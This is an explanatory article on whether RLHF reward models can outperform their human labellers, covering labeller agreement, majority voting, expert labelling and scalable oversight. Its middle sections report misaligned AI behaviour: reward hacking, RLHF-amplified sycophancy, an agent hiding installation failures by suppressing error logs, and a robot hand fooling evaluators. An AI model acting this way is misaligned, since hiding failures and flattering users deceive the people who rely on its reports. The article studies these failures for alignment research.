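# Can reward models become more accurate than the people who label their training data?

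## How human judgments become a reward, and what a ceiling means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system. Developers train it on human judgments, usually choices between two answers to the same request. They then train a second model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a core part of how companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers mainly use it for tasks with no automatic test of success, such as summarizing a story, where people have to judge whether the summary captures the point.

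The labellers who supply the judgments make mistakes, but a reward model trained on those judgments may still be better than the labellers, and a policy may be better than the reward model used to train it. Much of the dispute is about what "better" means and how to measure it, which matters more as AI systems take on work that labellers find hard to check.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

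*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard method in three steps. Labellers read a Reddit post and two candidate summaries, then chose the better summary. The OpenAI team collected about 65,000 of these comparisons, most of them judged by only one person.

The next step turns choices into scores. The reward model starts out as a language model, to which the researchers add a final layer that outputs a single number, r, for any given post and summary. What connects the number to the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank competitors from the results of their matches:

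P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the difference between the two scores counts. If A and B score the same, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being the labeller's choice. A lead of 2 gives A an 88% chance, and a lead of 4 gives it 98%. Training then looks for scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, by lowering the average of this loss over all comparisons:

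loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model gave the chosen summary an 88% chance of being preferred, and 2.13 if it gave only a 12% chance. The larger loss leads to a larger correction.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spelled out the assumptions under which a formula for sports results also describes labellers. Every output has a fixed true value. Each labeller perceives that value with some personal bias added, and picks whichever output then seems higher. The difference between the labeller's biases on the two outputs varies randomly, following a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. The formula follows exactly from these assumptions, and it predicts that labellers will disagree more often when the two outputs are close in value.

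They also pointed out that, unlike a player in a sport, an output in reward modelling usually appears in a single comparison, so nobody can estimate its score from its own record. On one public leaderboard of chatbots, by contrast, 130 models had played more than 26,000 matches each on average. The reward model has to find features that many outputs share and learn how much each affects the score. Pooling evidence across outputs in this way also gives labelling mistakes a chance to cancel out.

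In the last step the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards whatever scored well. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the post, y is the summary, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces that summary, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model would have produced it before this stage of training. The penalty grows as the policy moves further from that earlier model, and β sets its strength. This keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the new policy's outputs and repeat the process.

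### How often labellers agree

The founding papers reported low agreement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four outputs instead of the better of two. The authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on a task about positive sentiment and 46% on summaries. They attributed this to the lack of an unambiguous right answer, especially when the outputs are similar.

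A year later Stiennon and colleagues worked far more closely with their labellers, giving them detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. On two-way choices, where guessing gives 50%, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with labellers 77% of the time. (The margins of error are 4 points and 2 points, so the difference means little.) Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons with each other.

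Recent studies of much harder work found similar rates of agreement. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark built from real professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare finished work such as slide decks and spreadsheets. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed 71% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a study of long AI-written research reports, 16 experts with at least a master's degree agreed on 71.4% of verdicts across 5,651 pairs. Written criteria may help. Agreement was around 80% in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of legal comparisons labelled using a rubric, though its makers double-checked only 5% of the pairs.

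### Three quantities that people call the ceiling

If people agree only 73% of the time, whether a reward model can do better depends on which of three quantities we mean.

The easiest to measure is the reward model's score on a test set, meaning the share of comparisons on which its pick matches the label. When a label is wrong, even a flawless reward model is marked wrong. The same problem arises outside reward modelling. *TamilEOT* (2026), a project on detecting when a telephone caller has finished speaking, estimated that 97.1% of its test labels were right and warned that a measured accuracy much above that would mean agreeing with labeller error. This kind of ceiling comes from the test, so better test labels raise it without any change to the model.

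Real accuracy is how often the reward model picks the output that is in fact better. The mathematics does not make the labellers' own accuracy a ceiling on it. Suppose that in each of 100 similar pairs, one summary contains an invented detail and the other does not. Of the 100 labels, 84 favour the faithful summary and 16, through haste, favour the other. The loss is lowest when the reward model gives the faithful summary an 84% chance of being preferred, which is a lead of about 1.7 in reward. With that lead, the reward model picks the better summary in all 100 pairs, although the labellers did so in only 84. If most of the labellers had shared the error of overlooking the invented detail, the same arithmetic would have given the lead to the worse summary.

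Measuring real accuracy requires gold labels, the best available answers, from a source other than the original labellers. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it, because a good result shows only that the model has learned to match those people's judgments, including their quirks.

Developers ultimately want a good policy, and a policy can produce better work than people do. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred their smaller policy's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Choosing the better summary is evidently easier than writing a good one, at least here. But a policy can also do worse than its reward model's accuracy would suggest, since training may lead it to outputs whose scores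 are wrongly high (reward hacking). A test on a fixed set of pairs is therefore not enough to tell how good the policy will be.

### What 73% agreement implies

Some algebra shows how far apart the test score and real accuracy can be. Suppose two labellers are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

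*Structured Credal Learning* (2026) contains the same result from the other side, for two annotators with any error rates: they disagree exactly when one of them errs and the other does not. Setting the agreement rate to 0.73 and solving gives p ≈ 0.84. So people who agree 73% of the time may each be right 84% of the time. (With the 4-point margin of error on the original figure, the answer runs from about 81% to 87%.)

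A reward model tested against labels from one such person matches a label when both are right or both are wrong. If the model's true accuracy is q, the labeller's is p, and their errors are independent, the model's score is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

| Reward model's real accuracy | Score against the labels |
|---|---|
| 70% | 64% |
| 84% (same as the labellers) | 73% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 100% | 84% |

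A perfect reward model scores 84%. One that is right 90% of the time scores only 77%, even though it is clearly better than the people who labelled the test. A reward model that is as accurate as a single labeller scores 73%, which is the agreement rate, so a more accurate model can score up to 11 points higher.

On news summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model matched labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, and labellers matched each other 66.9% of the time. On the assumptions above, the labellers were right about 79% of the time and the reward model about 78%, so the model was roughly as accurate as one labeller.

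*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* needs the opposite correction. It treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels, and presents its own model, at 65.68%, as having closed most of the gap. But the test labels are majority votes of at least three experts. Agreement of 71.4% implies that each expert is right about 83% of the time, so a majority of three is right about 92% of the time. A perfect model would then score about 92%, and a score of 65.68% corresponds to a real accuracy of about 69%, well below a single expert's 83%.

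All of this rests on three assumptions, and each can fail.

The assumption of equal difficulty is the most obviously false, and the Bradley-Terry model contradicts it. Suppose that labellers always get 46% of the pairs right and guess at random on the other 54%. They again agree 73% of the time, but their average accuracy is now also 73%, and a perfect reward model tested on their labels would score 73% too. If errors are independent and labellers do no worse than chance on any kind of pair, 73% agreement is compatible with any average accuracy from 73% to 84%. The upper-bound claim about research reports would be correct if every disagreement came from a pair on which the labellers were guessing at random.

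Good evidence indicates that some comparisons are harder to judge than others. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged answers to their own questions and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, including 73.9% of those where their first preference had been strong and 58.6% of those where it had been slight. The sample is small, but differences in taste between people can't explain the changed choices, because each person was judging which answer they themselves would prefer to receive.

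One result suggests that labellers' disagreements are not all toss-ups, at least for summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues replaced a single labeller's verdict with the majority of three, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If the disagreements had all been toss-ups, extra votes would have added nothing. We would expect a rise to about 78% if errors were independent and every comparison were equally difficult.

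That result is consistent with the assumption of independence but cannot confirm it. When labellers and researchers make the same mistake, it counts as agreement, so shared errors make the implied accuracy too high by an amount that can't be determined from agreement rates. Applying the formula to the 95% agreement among researchers who had discussed a comparison would imply an accuracy of 97%, but their judgments were no longer independent after the discussion.

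Finally, the calculation assumes there is a correct answer about which output is better. There usually is one for a legal claim or a sum, but there may not be for tone or style. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical framework for human labelling, separates labellers' errors from real differences in how people interpret a text, which are common in judgments of toxicity or sentiment. The research-report study found a similar pattern, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

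Labellers sometimes disagree only because they interpret the question differently. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test of models that judge answers about images, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions. The rate at which all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%. When labellers still disagree after clear instructions because their tastes differ, a model can be "more accurate than the labellers" only in the sense that it better predicts what some group of people would choose.

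### Two ways to test whether a model has passed its teachers

Experiments on this question need a case where somebody knows the right answers but the teacher does not. Researchers have two main ways of arranging one.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human labeller with a small model, the weak teacher. They trained a larger model, the strong student, on the small model's labels, mistakes and all. They also trained a copy of the larger model on gold labels, to see what it could do with proper teaching. Their measure is the performance gap recovered, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as a fraction:

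PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with gold labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the large model reaches 90% when trained on gold labels, and the student trained on the weak teacher's labels reaches 75%. The student has recovered 15 of a possible 30 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with gold labels. Any value above 0 means the student is more accurate than the teacher that labeled its data. But PGR doesn't show how large the improvement is. If the teacher is right 88% of the time, the student 89%, and the model trained on gold labels 90%, PGR is also 0.5, though the student gained only one point.

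The other arrangement keeps people in the experiment. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed finding a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, which she called "sandwiching" the model. The less capable group then tries to get expert-quality work or judgments out of the model. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a language model give sound medical advice. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) set out rules for the experiment. The non-experts may use the model however they like but may not get help from the experts or their books, and the experts only grade the result at the end.

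In their first trial, the researchers simplified this by using an answer key in place of the experts. Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions with a chat assistant's help, and they beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points. The sandwich design requires a model that outperforms the unaided participants, so the researchers had to leave out one person in each group of five who did better alone than the model did. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the sandwich design to people who cannot program and who direct a coding model in plain language.

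Researchers disagree about which ceiling limits reward models in practice and how to raise it. Some think labellers' shared mistakes set the ceiling, because a reward model that fits its data well will reproduce them. Others expect that more skilled labellers, with more time and clearer instructions, would raise it. Work on training strong models with weaker supervisors rests on the hope that a capable model has already learned much of what it needs, so that flawed labels need only indicate the right task. Others want AI to help with the grading by writing critiques, breaking large judgments into small ones or supplying the labels itself. Advocates of debate would have two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge, betting that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one.

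## The view that labellers' shared mistakes set the limit

People who hold this view accept that random errors cancel out over many labels, but they worry about errors that labellers share. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) wrote in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that RLHF is "fundamentally limited by the capacity of humans to correctly evaluate model output." They expected that even experienced experts would soon be unable to judge AI work reliably, and warned that training a model hard on systematically flawed human judgments could produce dangerous policies.

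The results from the researchers' own reviewers give some support to this view. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, yet they caught fewer planted bugs than language models did. The researchers attributed this first to short reviews, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular libraries, then to the difficulty of the bugs. A second reviewer from the same pool may well have the same gap in knowledge and miss the same bug.

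In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divided the problems with RLHF into tractable and fundamental ones. They called a problem fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They classed two problems with human judgment as fundamental. The first is that people judge difficult work badly even with perfect information and plenty of time. In one experiment they cite, evaluators with no time limit missed over half the critical errors in model-written summaries. The second is that people can be misled, and a reward model learns what they approve of, which may differ from what is good. They classed careless mistakes as tractable, but noted that annotators may make the same ones.

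In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues argued that superhuman AI will need "superhuman feedback" and that reward models trained on human preferences may be "bottlenecked by human performance level". A second bottleneck is that developers usually freeze the reward model before training the policy, so the reward model can't improve as the policy does. They proposed a model that grades its own answers and trains on the grades. They reported that the model's grading improved, but they measured this by agreement with human rankings, which can't show whether the model has become a better judge than the people who made the rankings.

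Paul Christiano, who helped introduce RLHF, told reporters in October 2026 that it is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point", according to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. He also predicted that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) add in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them.

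### What a reward model learns from unlimited labels

Behind these statements is the same arithmetic that would favour the summary with the invented detail if most labellers overlooked it. In general form, if a share p of labellers would choose output A over output B, and the reward model gives A a probability q of being chosen, its average loss is

average loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q equals p. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model reaches that point when

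r(A) − r(B) = log[p / (1 − p)]

If 30% of labellers choose A, the best-fitting reward model scores A 0.85 lower than B. The calculation doesn't include which output is actually better. If A is the correct answer, the reward model has learned the labellers' mistake, and another million labels would only make the estimate of that 30% more precise.

The same holds for language models trained to act as judges. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that when a judge states a probability and is rewarded for accuracy under either of two common scoring rules, it earns the most by stating exactly the share of annotators who prefer each output. The paper calls this probability "truthful", but it only describes what the annotators prefer.

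Labellers' mistakes can survive averaging even if the labellers don't influence one another, as long as each of them leans the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this reasoning to labellers' working conditions. If stress or distressing material changes what labellers reward, the changes average out when they vary at random from person to person, but not when the conditions push most labellers in one direction for a long period, even if their individual states are independent. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis, but nobody has yet measured the effect in real preference data.

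Another weakness of comparisons is that they record which output won but not by how much. In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always recognize that one kind of action is worth 1. They rate another kind at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, because they overlook its value. The first kind wins 60% of comparisons, so a reward model ranks it higher, even though the second averages 4 in the evaluators' own incomplete judgments.

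### A worked example with 1,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons, each between a correct answer and an incorrect one. On 800 ordinary comparisons, each labeller is right 90% of the time. On the other 200, the wrong answer looks better, perhaps because it is more confident and detailed, and each labeller is right only 30% of the time. If each comparison gets one label, about 780 labels will be right (720 on the ordinary comparisons and 60 on the misleading ones), or 78% overall.

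A reward model that learns the majority view perfectly gets all 800 ordinary comparisons right and all 200 misleading ones wrong, which limits its accuracy to 80%.

Paying for several labels on each comparison and taking the majority leads to the same place, by an odd route:

| Labels per comparison | Right among 800 ordinary | Right among 200 misleading | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 60 | 78.0% |
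| 3 | 778 | 43 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 793 | 33 | 82.6% |
| 15 | 800 | 10 | 81.0% |
| No limit | 800 | 0 | 80.0% |

With few votes, the correct answer sometimes wins a majority in a misleading comparison by luck. Extra votes make the majority right more often on ordinary comparisons and wrong more often on misleading ones, and after five votes the second effect is larger. A reward model can end up near the bottom row even with one label per comparison, because it pools evidence from pairs that look alike.

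The limit therefore depends on how many comparisons most labellers get wrong, and their average accuracy is a poor guide to it. Labellers who were right only 60% of the time on every kind of comparison could in principle train a perfect reward model, although their average is 18 points lower than in the example.

The developer would have trouble noticing any of this. Two labellers would agree on 77% of these comparisons, and anyone who assumed independent errors and equal difficulty would conclude that each labeller is right about 87% of the time, when the true figure is 78%. Testing on fresh labels would make matters worse, because a developer who chose between reward models by test score would keep the less accurate one. The model that has learned the majority view would match 86% of the labels, while a model that always picked the correct answer would match only 78%.

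Lambert and Calandra reported in *The Alignment Ceiling* that early reward models typically reached at most 60–75% accuracy on held-out labels. They also called for research into the true upper bounds for different types of preference data. We can't infer from such scores how much of the labellers' shared error a reward model has learned, because random mistakes and differences in taste also affect them.

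### Why the comparisons don't reveal the errors

The labels alone don't give any algorithm enough information to pick out the 200 misleading comparisons and reverse their labels. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which studies the broader problem of working out what people want from what they do. They treat behaviour as the product of two hidden parts: a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into choices and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

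In the example, 70% of labellers choose the wrong answer in the misleading comparisons. They may want correct answers but be fooled by the confident style, or they may prefer confident answers and be choosing what they want. Both explanations predict the same labels, but a policy trained on the second would learn to sound confident.

Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this fails here, because a person who wants precisely what they choose is among the simplest explanations available, with no biases to describe. And for any sensible account of someone's wants and biases, there is another of similar complexity in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans perversely. (This part of their argument is only semi-formal, since simplicity depends on the language used to write the explanation down.)

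Labellers' errors therefore can't be found from their choices alone, without an assumption from outside the data, such as that someone grading arithmetic wants the right sum. People make assumptions like this all the time and often agree about when someone else is being irrational. A developer can still add gold labels, or tell the algorithm which kinds of comparison people tend to get wrong.

### When labellers see only part of the work

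Labellers can make the same mistakes without sharing a prejudice or lacking skill, because an AI system may do something that none of them can see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this formally in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They started from an earlier result about the favourable case, in which labellers see everything the AI did and their errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Unlimited comparisons then determine the value of every course of action, up to a constant that doesn't affect which is best.

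Labellers who see only part of what happened have to guess the rest. They value each observation at the average value of the events that could have produced it, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Lang and colleagues proved that, when the same events always produce the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy that scores best on these estimates, so the policy learns to look good to the labeller.

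In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs software and the labeller reads a log of its work. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. When the log contains no message about a package, the labeller can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried it, failed and hid the failure.

Suppose a skipped installation is worth 0, a failure that the agent reports is worth −1, and a failure that it hides is worth −3. A labeller who thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log conceals a failure will value that log at −0.3, and so prefer it to a log with an honest error message, valued at −1. If the agent did hide a failure, the labeller has rewarded the worst of the three outcomes. The labeller would prefer the honest log only if they put the chance of concealment above one in three. Hiring more labellers doesn't help if they all read the same log and trust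 it equally.

Too much suspicion causes the opposite mistake. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. A labeller who takes this silence as a sign that the agent did nothing will push the agent to produce long logs that nobody wants.

Lang and colleagues then asked whether it would help to build exact knowledge of what labellers see and believe into the training. In three of four small simulated cases, this led to the best policy where ordinary RLHF had not. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The comparisons therefore reveal only the average value of those two outcomes, so the algorithm cannot learn from any amount of data that hiding errors is bad.

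How serious this barrier is depends on how hard it is to show labellers more. Casper and colleagues class hidden information as a tractable problem. They describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to move into the evaluators' line of sight instead, because the evaluators couldn't tell the difference from a flat image. A second camera angle would presumably have revealed the failure. When an agent produces thousands of lines of logs, labellers may have the information but not enough time to read it. Casper and colleagues accept that limits on time and attention can have the same effect as missing information.

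### How training enlarges a shared error

In the worked example, misleading comparisons make up a fifth of the data, but they may matter much more by the end of training because the policy moves towards whatever scores well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this effect for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. If labellers favour agreement strongly enough, the reward model gives agreeing answers higher scores, and training makes them more common.

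Suppose that 20% of a model's answers agree with the user's mistake before training, and that 70% of labellers prefer agreement, which leads the reward model to score every agreeing answer 0.85 higher than every answer that corrects the user. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.85/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. If β is 1, agreement rises from 20% to 37%. If β is one third, so that the penalty is weaker, agreement rises to 76%.

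The effect also depends on how many of the original answers agreed with the mistake. If only 0.1% had, the weaker penalty would raise the figure to just 1.3%. Shapira and colleagues point out that this process has little to amplify when a model is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. But in their experiments reward models often favoured agreement, and this changed the language models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

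### What the argument leaves open

Even if shared mistakes set the limit, a reward model can be more accurate than a single labeller. In the worked example it beats one labeller by only two points, but if the misleading comparisons made up 2% of the total, it would reach 98% accuracy, compared with about 89% for a single labeller. Finding out which case is closer to reality requires measuring how much labelling error people share.

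The argument also assumes that the model learns which answers are better only from the labels. But the reward model is built from a language model pretrained on an enormous amount of text, and some researchers think this pretraining supplies much of what the labels lack. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, said that pretraining on human data produces a model that "understands human values fairly innately". Such a model might learn from the labels a general rule of picking correct answers, and apply it to the misleading comparisons too.

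Training would still tend to move the reward model away from the rule. In the worked example, a reward model that always favours the correct answer with the same confidence can reach an average loss of 0.53 at best, while one that also learns where labellers go wrong can reach 0.38. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training would produce the second kind of model. Real training uses limited data and often stops early, so a model that can already identify the right answers may never learn the labellers' mistakes.

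## The view that better human labels can raise the limit

Other researchers accept that shared errors limit a reward model but trace many of those errors to how developers organise labelling. A labeller with two minutes, a vague instruction and no knowledge of tax law will probably pick whichever answer to a tax question sounds more confident, and so will other labellers in that position. If these researchers are right, developers could prevent many shared errors by giving labellers more time, clearer instructions and questions on subjects they know.

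Those conditions vary widely. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, labelling a pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. Yasunaga and colleagues paid their experts $250 an hour, or about $21 for five minutes. For *OSReward* (2026), a test of reward models for agents that operate computers, six graduate students and three senior reviewers spent roughly 800 hours. Three of the students judged each recording independently and wrote down their reasons, partly to discourage snap judgments. The reviewers settled disagreements.

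### Clearer instructions

Yasunaga and colleagues raised unanimous agreement on whether an answer was correct from 61% to 75% by rewriting the annotators' instructions after pilot rounds. Some annotators had flagged trivial doubts, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't show which. The researchers then instructed them to ignore ambiguous points but to count major omissions as errors. A caption that reads "this is a photo of a person" may contain nothing false but still be bad because it leaves out too much.

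If errors are independent and all items are equally hard, three annotators who are each right with probability p all agree with probability p³ + (1 − p)³. Under those assumptions, the new instructions raised each annotator's accuracy from about 85% to 91%. The true gain may be smaller, because annotators who learn the same convention will agree more often whether or not the convention is good.

Instructions can also remove an error that labellers share. In an earlier OpenAI project by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers liked summaries that copied sentences from the original, so the trained model produced summaries that the labellers rated highly and the researchers thought fairly poor. More labels from the same people would not have helped. For the next project, Stiennon and colleagues did many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few labellers before writing the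 instructions. In paid training, new labellers learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They also wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post, because a reader who already knows the story tends to overlook ambiguities. These labellers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The two projects differed in other ways too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one step.

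Raters can agree almost perfectly when they are given detailed criteria. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, human raters gave the same pass or fail verdict 99.8% of the time. The experts who compared whole pieces of work for GDPval agreed 71% of the time. But the MKA raters were checking computed values, required fields and formatting rules. Someone had already decided which points mattered, and if that person left out an important one, every rater would miss it.

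### More attention

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed what happens when labellers look harder at some comparisons than at others. In this model, the log odds that a labeller chooses A over B are

log[P(A chosen) / P(B chosen)] = b + a × (true value of A − true value of B)

where a measures attention and b is any habit unrelated to quality, such as picking the first answer. An even split of votes can mean that A and B are almost equally good. It can also mean that one has a serious flaw that few labellers looked closely enough to notice, and the votes alone can't distinguish the two cases. When a is small, halving it roughly quadruples the minimum number of labels needed to tell which answer is better.

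When labellers pay more attention to some comparisons than others, the final ranking can be wrong even if the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst, and each pair gets 100 votes. A beats B by 60 to 40. A also beats C by only 60 to 40, because labellers skim that comparison, while B beats C by 88 to 12. In total, B has 128 votes and A has 120. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their total votes, so it puts B first.

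The effect may be small in practice. Xing tested about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and found that no set of scores, with one score per chatbot, could fit the votes to within sampling noise. But the best set lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and pooling different users and questions could have caused some of that loss.

Decision times may help identify the comparisons that need a closer look. In one experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference. Labelling companies typically record decision times, but nobody has yet shown that using them improves a reward model.

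### Extra votes and expert labellers

Attention won't help labellers who lack the knowledge to see what is wrong. A developer can then ask more people or better-qualified ones. In the example of 800 ordinary and 200 misleading comparisons, general labellers are right on 90% of the ordinary comparisons and 30% of the misleading ones. Suppose experts do no better on the ordinary comparisons but are right on 60% of the misleading ones.

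| Votes per comparison | Majority of general labellers | Majority of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 82.1% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 93.0% |
| 7 | 82.3% | 94.0% |
| No limit | 80.0% | 100% |

With general labellers, accuracy peaks at five votes. The majority is then wrong on only about 7 of the 800 ordinary comparisons, so extra votes can correct little. Adding two more votes corrects 5 ordinary comparisons but makes the majority wrong on 7 more misleading ones.

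With experts, extra votes help on both kinds of comparison, because experts are right more than 50% of the time even on misleading ones. Switching to experts adds 6 percentage points of accuracy with one vote, almost 12 with seven and 20 in the limit. Training that raised general labellers' accuracy on misleading comparisons from 30% to 45%, still below 50%, would raise the accuracy of single votes from 78% to 81% but leave the limit at 80%.

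No study has measured how often experts exceed 50% accuracy on the misleading comparisons in real preference data, but there is evidence that they catch errors that checking only the final result would miss. Yasunaga and colleagues gave experts AI answers to college-level and mathematical questions. All the answers reached the correct final result, but the experts found flawed reasoning in about 40% of them.

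Agreement is a poor guide to whether experts are worth their cost. The GDPval experts were also judging style and layout, on which professionals can reasonably differ, so some of their disagreements may not be errors. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024), graders with more experience or a higher degree generally agreed with each other no more than other graders did. Agreement on elegance, readability and documentation was barely better than chance in every group. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a public dataset in which two people with a graduate degree in the subject and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each comparison. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports chance-corrected agreement of only 0.27 in that dataset. Experts could still be more accurate than other labellers without agreeing more, if each notices different flaws.

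Extra votes also use up money that could pay for new comparisons. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of translation ratings, found that one rating on each of n documents gave more stable rankings of translation systems than two ratings on half as many. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used data on emotions in conversation, found that spreading a fixed budget over more items did better in all 15 cases tested. In all three of its datasets, a second extra vote improved predictions by less than 40% as much as the first. Neither study trained a reward model, but the same reasoning applies because a reward model can average out random errors across similar items. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single label per comparison for this reason. Several votes make more sense for test sets, where each label has to be right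 on its own.

### Discarding doubtful labels

Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering out the worst labels generally made their reward model less accurate. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than the others, but keeping them was still better than dropping them. Leaving out labels from the people who agreed least with their colleagues didn't help either. A label that is right 60% of the time carries only about a tenth as much information as one that is right 80% of the time, but a reward model can still learn from thousands of these weaker labels.

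Later results are mixed. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reported that a reward model trained on a high-quality subset beat one trained on all the noisy data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 12 million unchecked pairs added almost nothing, while checked ones helped. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues removed the least confident labels from MultiPref and trained a policy on the rest. The policy's win rate rose from 43.7% to 45.2% on one benchmark and fell from 39.5% to 38.7% on another. The findings may differ because Stiennon and colleagues had already trained and screened their labellers, so even their worst labels were probably better than guesses.

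Filtering by agreement can raise average accuracy while discarding most of the misleading comparisons in which somebody noticed the problem. Suppose the developer in the example collects three votes on each comparison and keeps only the unanimous ones. About 658 of the 1,000 comparisons remain, and 89% of their labels are right, up from 82% for a simple majority. But 74 of the remaining comparisons are misleading, and about 69 of those have the wrong label.

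Annotators can resolve some disagreements by discussing them. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked AI-written research reports separately, discussed any differences, and discarded a case only if they still couldn't agree. Discussion lets an annotator who has spotted a flaw point it out to the others, which a vote doesn't allow.

### Asking labellers for reasons

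When a label records only which of two answers a person chose, the reward model has to infer the reason. Two groups have tried to supply the reason by training on critiques written by people. Both used generative reward models, which write a comparison of the two answers before giving a verdict. Using AI-written critiques to help labellers is a separate proposal.

Developers usually reward such a model whenever its verdict matches the label, but with only two options it will often be right for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20–30% of correct verdicts typically came with a flawed critique, and 44% did for one small model. Their method gives no reward for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus if the critique's main arguments match those of a human critic. On 49 examples that the researchers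 checked by hand, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed critiques correctly 92% of the time when it matched them against a human critique, but only 73% of the time when it was asked whether they were sound.

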